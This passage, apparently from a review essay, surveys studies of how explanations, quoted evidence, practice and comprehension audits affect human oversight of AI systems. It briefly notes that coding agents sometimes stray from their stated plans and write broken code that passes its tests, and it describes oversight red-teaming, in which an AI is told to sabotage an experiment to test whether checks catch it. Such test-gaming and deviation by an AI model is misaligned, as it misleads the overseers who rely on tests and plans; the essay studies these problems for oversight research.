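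Length had little effect on accuracy. In the 2018 study, accuracy fell slightly as explanations got longer, though only the result for medicine remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any kind of complexity on accuracy. Participants in both studies were told to put accuracy before speed, and those who failed the practice questions were dropped, which left 452 of 600 people in the first study and 367 of 900 in the second. An overseer with a long queue of files may not be as careful.

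Participants in the 2018 study only had to check whether a recommendation matched its explanation, which was also one of the three tasks in the later study. If a program had recommended a harmful medicine and given a rule that called for it, the correct answer would have been that they matched. So these results show how quickly people can use an explanation, but not whether it helps them notice that the system is wrong.

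### What short explanations leave out

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways of simplifying an explanation. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. The study's music recommender found 15 listeners with similar tastes and then chose songs by a vote among 100 small decision procedures. Showing only five of the listeners makes the explanation less complete, while replacing the 100 procedures with a single rule about one feature, such as tempo, makes it less sound.

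The researchers gave 17 people without a computer science background one of four versions, and asked them after each song why the system had recommended it. They scored each person's mental model by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. People who got the fullest and most accurate version had three of the top four scores, and only they correctly described how the system chose songs. Most people with a medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that version to work best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. Participants found the single rule more mentally demanding and lost trust in it.

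The study had only four or five people per group, so it can't give a reliable effect size. It still suggests a risk with minimal explanations, which leave out information by design. An overseer who always sees three inputs may come to believe that the system uses only three.

Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to overreliance. Giving short explanations or none prevented the overreliance but reduced trust.

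One compromise is to start with a summary and let the reader open more detail. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports that detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than summaries. People who opened the details step by step took in much more content than those who read summaries, with about as much mental effort. Participants preferred summaries because they found them comfortable, but summaries may leave out information an overseer needs.

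### A simpler model and the same mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested simplicity and error detection together in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some people learned that it used two of the facts, and others that it used all eight. Within each group, only some saw the formula.

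The two-feature formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. People who saw it predicted the model's output much better than the other groups did. The published test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller.

This didn't lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw no formula and thought the model used eight features, although everyone would have done better by copying the model. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added more than a million dollars for the bathrooms, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see a formula, whether with two features or eight, corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations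 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, which repeated the test with lower prices.

The two-feature formula, which didn't include bedrooms, contained everything people needed to catch the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers drew attention away from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, some people saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning moved their estimates about 0.35 standard deviations further from the model's inflated price. The formula again made people worse at correcting the price if they saw no warning, but it had no significant effect on those who saw one.

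A line about what is unusual in the case may therefore help an overseer more than a short account of the reasoning. However, the researchers picked the unusual apartments themselves, while a real system would need some way to recognise them. The participants were also members of the public, and an estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment without a warning.

### Explanations that make people agree

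Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but those studies tested systems that were much more accurate than the people using them. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, and relying on the AI alone would have raised it further.

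In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. In every condition with AI help, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But explanations gave no significant improvement over showing how confident the AI was. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled.

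A pilot study with 150 people suggests how this happens. When the program highlighted only the words that supported its answer, a reader could see the praise at the start of a review, stop there and miss the complaint at the end. Highlighting words for both answers reduced overreliance, but people were more accurate overall when they saw highlights for only one.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) offers a general reason for such results. It argues that making a system's reasoning clear isn't enough, because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. For example, if a program reports that a very large number is not prime and gives two factors, anyone can confirm this by multiplying them. But if it predicts that an applicant will probably repay a loan, no explanation can confirm the prediction when it is made. The paper argues that most tasks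 are more like the loan example, which limits how much any explanation can help.

This argument applies even to the sets of inputs that are proven sufficient. A loan officer who sees a proof that {guarantor} is sufficient knows what the bank's program will do with every applicant who has a guarantor, but not whether approving them is a good idea. The officer can learn something by phoning the guarantor, but only because the explanation happens to include a fact that a person can check.

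*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes people as weighing the effort and benefits of accepting the system's answer, doing the task alone, or verifying the answer, perhaps using the explanation. Suppose a loan officer needs 30 minutes to redo an assessment and 25 to work through the program's explanation. An officer who is too busy to redo the assessment will probably skip the explanation too, but is much more likely to check if the explanation points to one line of a payslip that takes a minute to verify. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance only when they make checking clearly less work. Shortening an explanation helps if what remains is quick to check, but a short assertion can be as hard to check as a long one.

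### Quoted evidence without a verdict

When AI systems are better than people at a task, people have less to add. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone confirmed this in 2024 with a meta-analysis of 106 studies. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding. People working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone, and the combination is more likely to succeed on tasks where people outperform the AI. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore looked for cases where people still had an advantage.

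They checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

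The fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, while people recruited online, who had general competence but no special fact-checking skill, were right 75.1 per cent of the time on their own. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62 per cent or less, its accuracy was only 60.5 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent for a majority vote of several people. Sending only these sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 per cent.

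The researchers then tested what to show people for the difficult sentences. They compared ten groups of about 72 people, each shown a different part of the fact-checker's output or none of it. The table gives the accuracy of individual people in six of these groups. The paper's text doesn't give exact figures for every case.

| What people saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
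| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse |
| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | significantly worse |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | no significant change | no significant change |

Only the search results with quotes significantly improved accuracy across all the difficult sentences, to 73.3 per cent. (Unaided accuracy is 69.3 per cent in the paper's chart but about 67 per cent based on the figures in the table, so the gain was between about four and six points.) Reasoning and a verdict helped people more when the fact-checker was right, but they also led people to accept its mistakes, so they did not help overall.

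The best display gave people several quotes, most of them a couple of sentences long, along with the search results. The verdict on its own was far shorter. It helped when it was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. Debate, in which people read two opposing arguments, was the longest display by far, and the researchers suspect that many people ignored it. Whether a display left the judgement to the reader seems to have mattered more than its length.

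The quotes may have done no harm because they were sound even when the verdict was wrong, since the fact-checker could find good evidence and then misread it. Also, nobody was selecting quotes to mislead, the way the broker's program selected facts about the loan applicant.

A company that compared the displays only by average accuracy might still choose to show the reasoning and verdict, because the fact-checker was right about most of the 1,918 sentences.

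### The effect of practice

The benefit of the quotes didn't last. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. For these more practised people, quotes made no significant difference on the difficult sentences (p = 0.65). The full display with verdict and confidence lowered their odds of a correct answer by about 27 per cent compared with no help.

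So the evidence helped only the novices. People with more practice still weren't protected against a misleading verdict. They were members of the public, however, and professional fact-checkers might respond differently.

The study achieved its best overall accuracy, 91.3 per cent, by sending the difficult sentences to people who saw quotes, compared with 89.3 per cent for people without help. Some of this difference may come from practice, because the group with quotes included people from earlier rounds. The researchers also chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which tends to inflate the result.

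Other trials with language models found similar trade-offs, according to their review. In 2023, Si and colleagues found that showing retrieved passages avoided overreliance in fact-checking, while contrasting explanations reduced it but made people reject more correct answers. In a 2024 study of disinformation by Schmitt and colleagues, written explanations improved the accuracy of non-experts but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. A 2025 study by He and colleagues reported that showing the steps of a decision can reduce blind trust but may also make people rely on the system too little.

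Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that asking people for their own decision first can also reduce overreliance. The third apartment experiment suggests the same. For an overseer who has time, deciding first may help more than any change to the explanation, but it uses up much of the time that a short explanation was meant to save.

### Experienced developers checking software agents

Software developers are among the few experts whose everyday oversight of AI has been studied. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The interviews were about agents that plan, write and change code with little supervision. Thirteen of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience, and all but one used agents several times a week.

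They rarely watched the agents work and mostly checked the results afterwards. Code that someone else wrote is slow to read, and agents produce a lot of it. After each correction, the developer may also have to review everything again, because the agent may have changed other parts. To cope with this, they used four shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
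- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes, or the agent's summary of them, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the work was in an area they didn't know.

The plan and the summary serve as short explanations. A plan is quick to check, but the agent writes it before doing the work, so it can't cover anything that goes wrong later. It is faithful only if the agent follows it, and one developer described agents that sometimes "go on a tangent". Passing tests are better evidence because they involve running the code, but poor tests can miss faults. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite studies that found agents writing broken code that passed its tests.

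The last shortcut makes it harder to separate experts from novices, because an experienced developer can be new to the language they are checking. One developer with years of experience in other languages released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Developers relied on the agent most where they were least able to check it, much as the cost-benefit account predicts, since unfamiliar code takes longest to check. But they didn't always take shortcuts, and another developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

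The interviews recorded what developers say they do and did not measure how many errors they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, whereas agents now do larger ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

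### Auditing what the overseer understands

Approvals alone don't show whether anyone understood the work. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183 per cent. Another person reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no detected AI use, the same share as before. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of the earlier rate for these changes, and to 36 per cent of that rate for changes with evidence of AI use.

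These figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments per line could mean that reviewers paid less attention or that the code had fewer obvious problems. Public projects may also differ from the private work of the leading companies.

Bodkin and colleagues cite more direct evidence that relying on AI can reduce understanding. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), using AI to learn a new programming library impaired developers' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. An overseer who learns a subject through an AI system may therefore be less able to judge that system's work.

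Their proposed remedy is a comprehension audit, a kind of oral examination for the people responsible for a piece of AI research:

1. Independent auditors choose a finished piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They pick some at random and others because there are signs that nobody reviewed them closely.
2. They study the work and prepare questions, then call in the people responsible at short notice, so that there is little time to cram.
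3. The contributors explain the design, the code and the decisions behind them. They may use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer. Someone in the group must understand each important part.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until someone shows that they understand it.

The contributors don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, beyond what the field generally understands. They need to understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and know the results well.

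Random audits can reveal a widespread problem without covering every piece of work. If a quarter of the pieces would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Random audits could easily miss a single dangerous piece of work that nobody understood, so auditors also need warning signs to help them choose what to check.

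The audits set a much higher standard than a minimal explanation can meet alone. Someone who had read only an agent's three-line summary would probably fail the first follow-up question. The method therefore suits important decisions in AI research, where a team can spend days on one piece of work, but not an anaesthetist during surgery or a loan officer with forty files to review. No frontier lab has piloted the audits, and the grading rules are untested.

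A pass also wouldn't prove that the contributors can catch errors. They might explain a design perfectly and still overlook a flaw in it. Similarly, people who could predict the apartment model's prices failed to correct a price that was far too high. Bodkin and colleagues describe another proposal, by Chan and colleagues, called oversight red-teaming, which tests detection directly. For example, a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment and see whether the company's normal checks caught it. The proposal emphasises automated checks, but a company could run the same test on its human reviewers.
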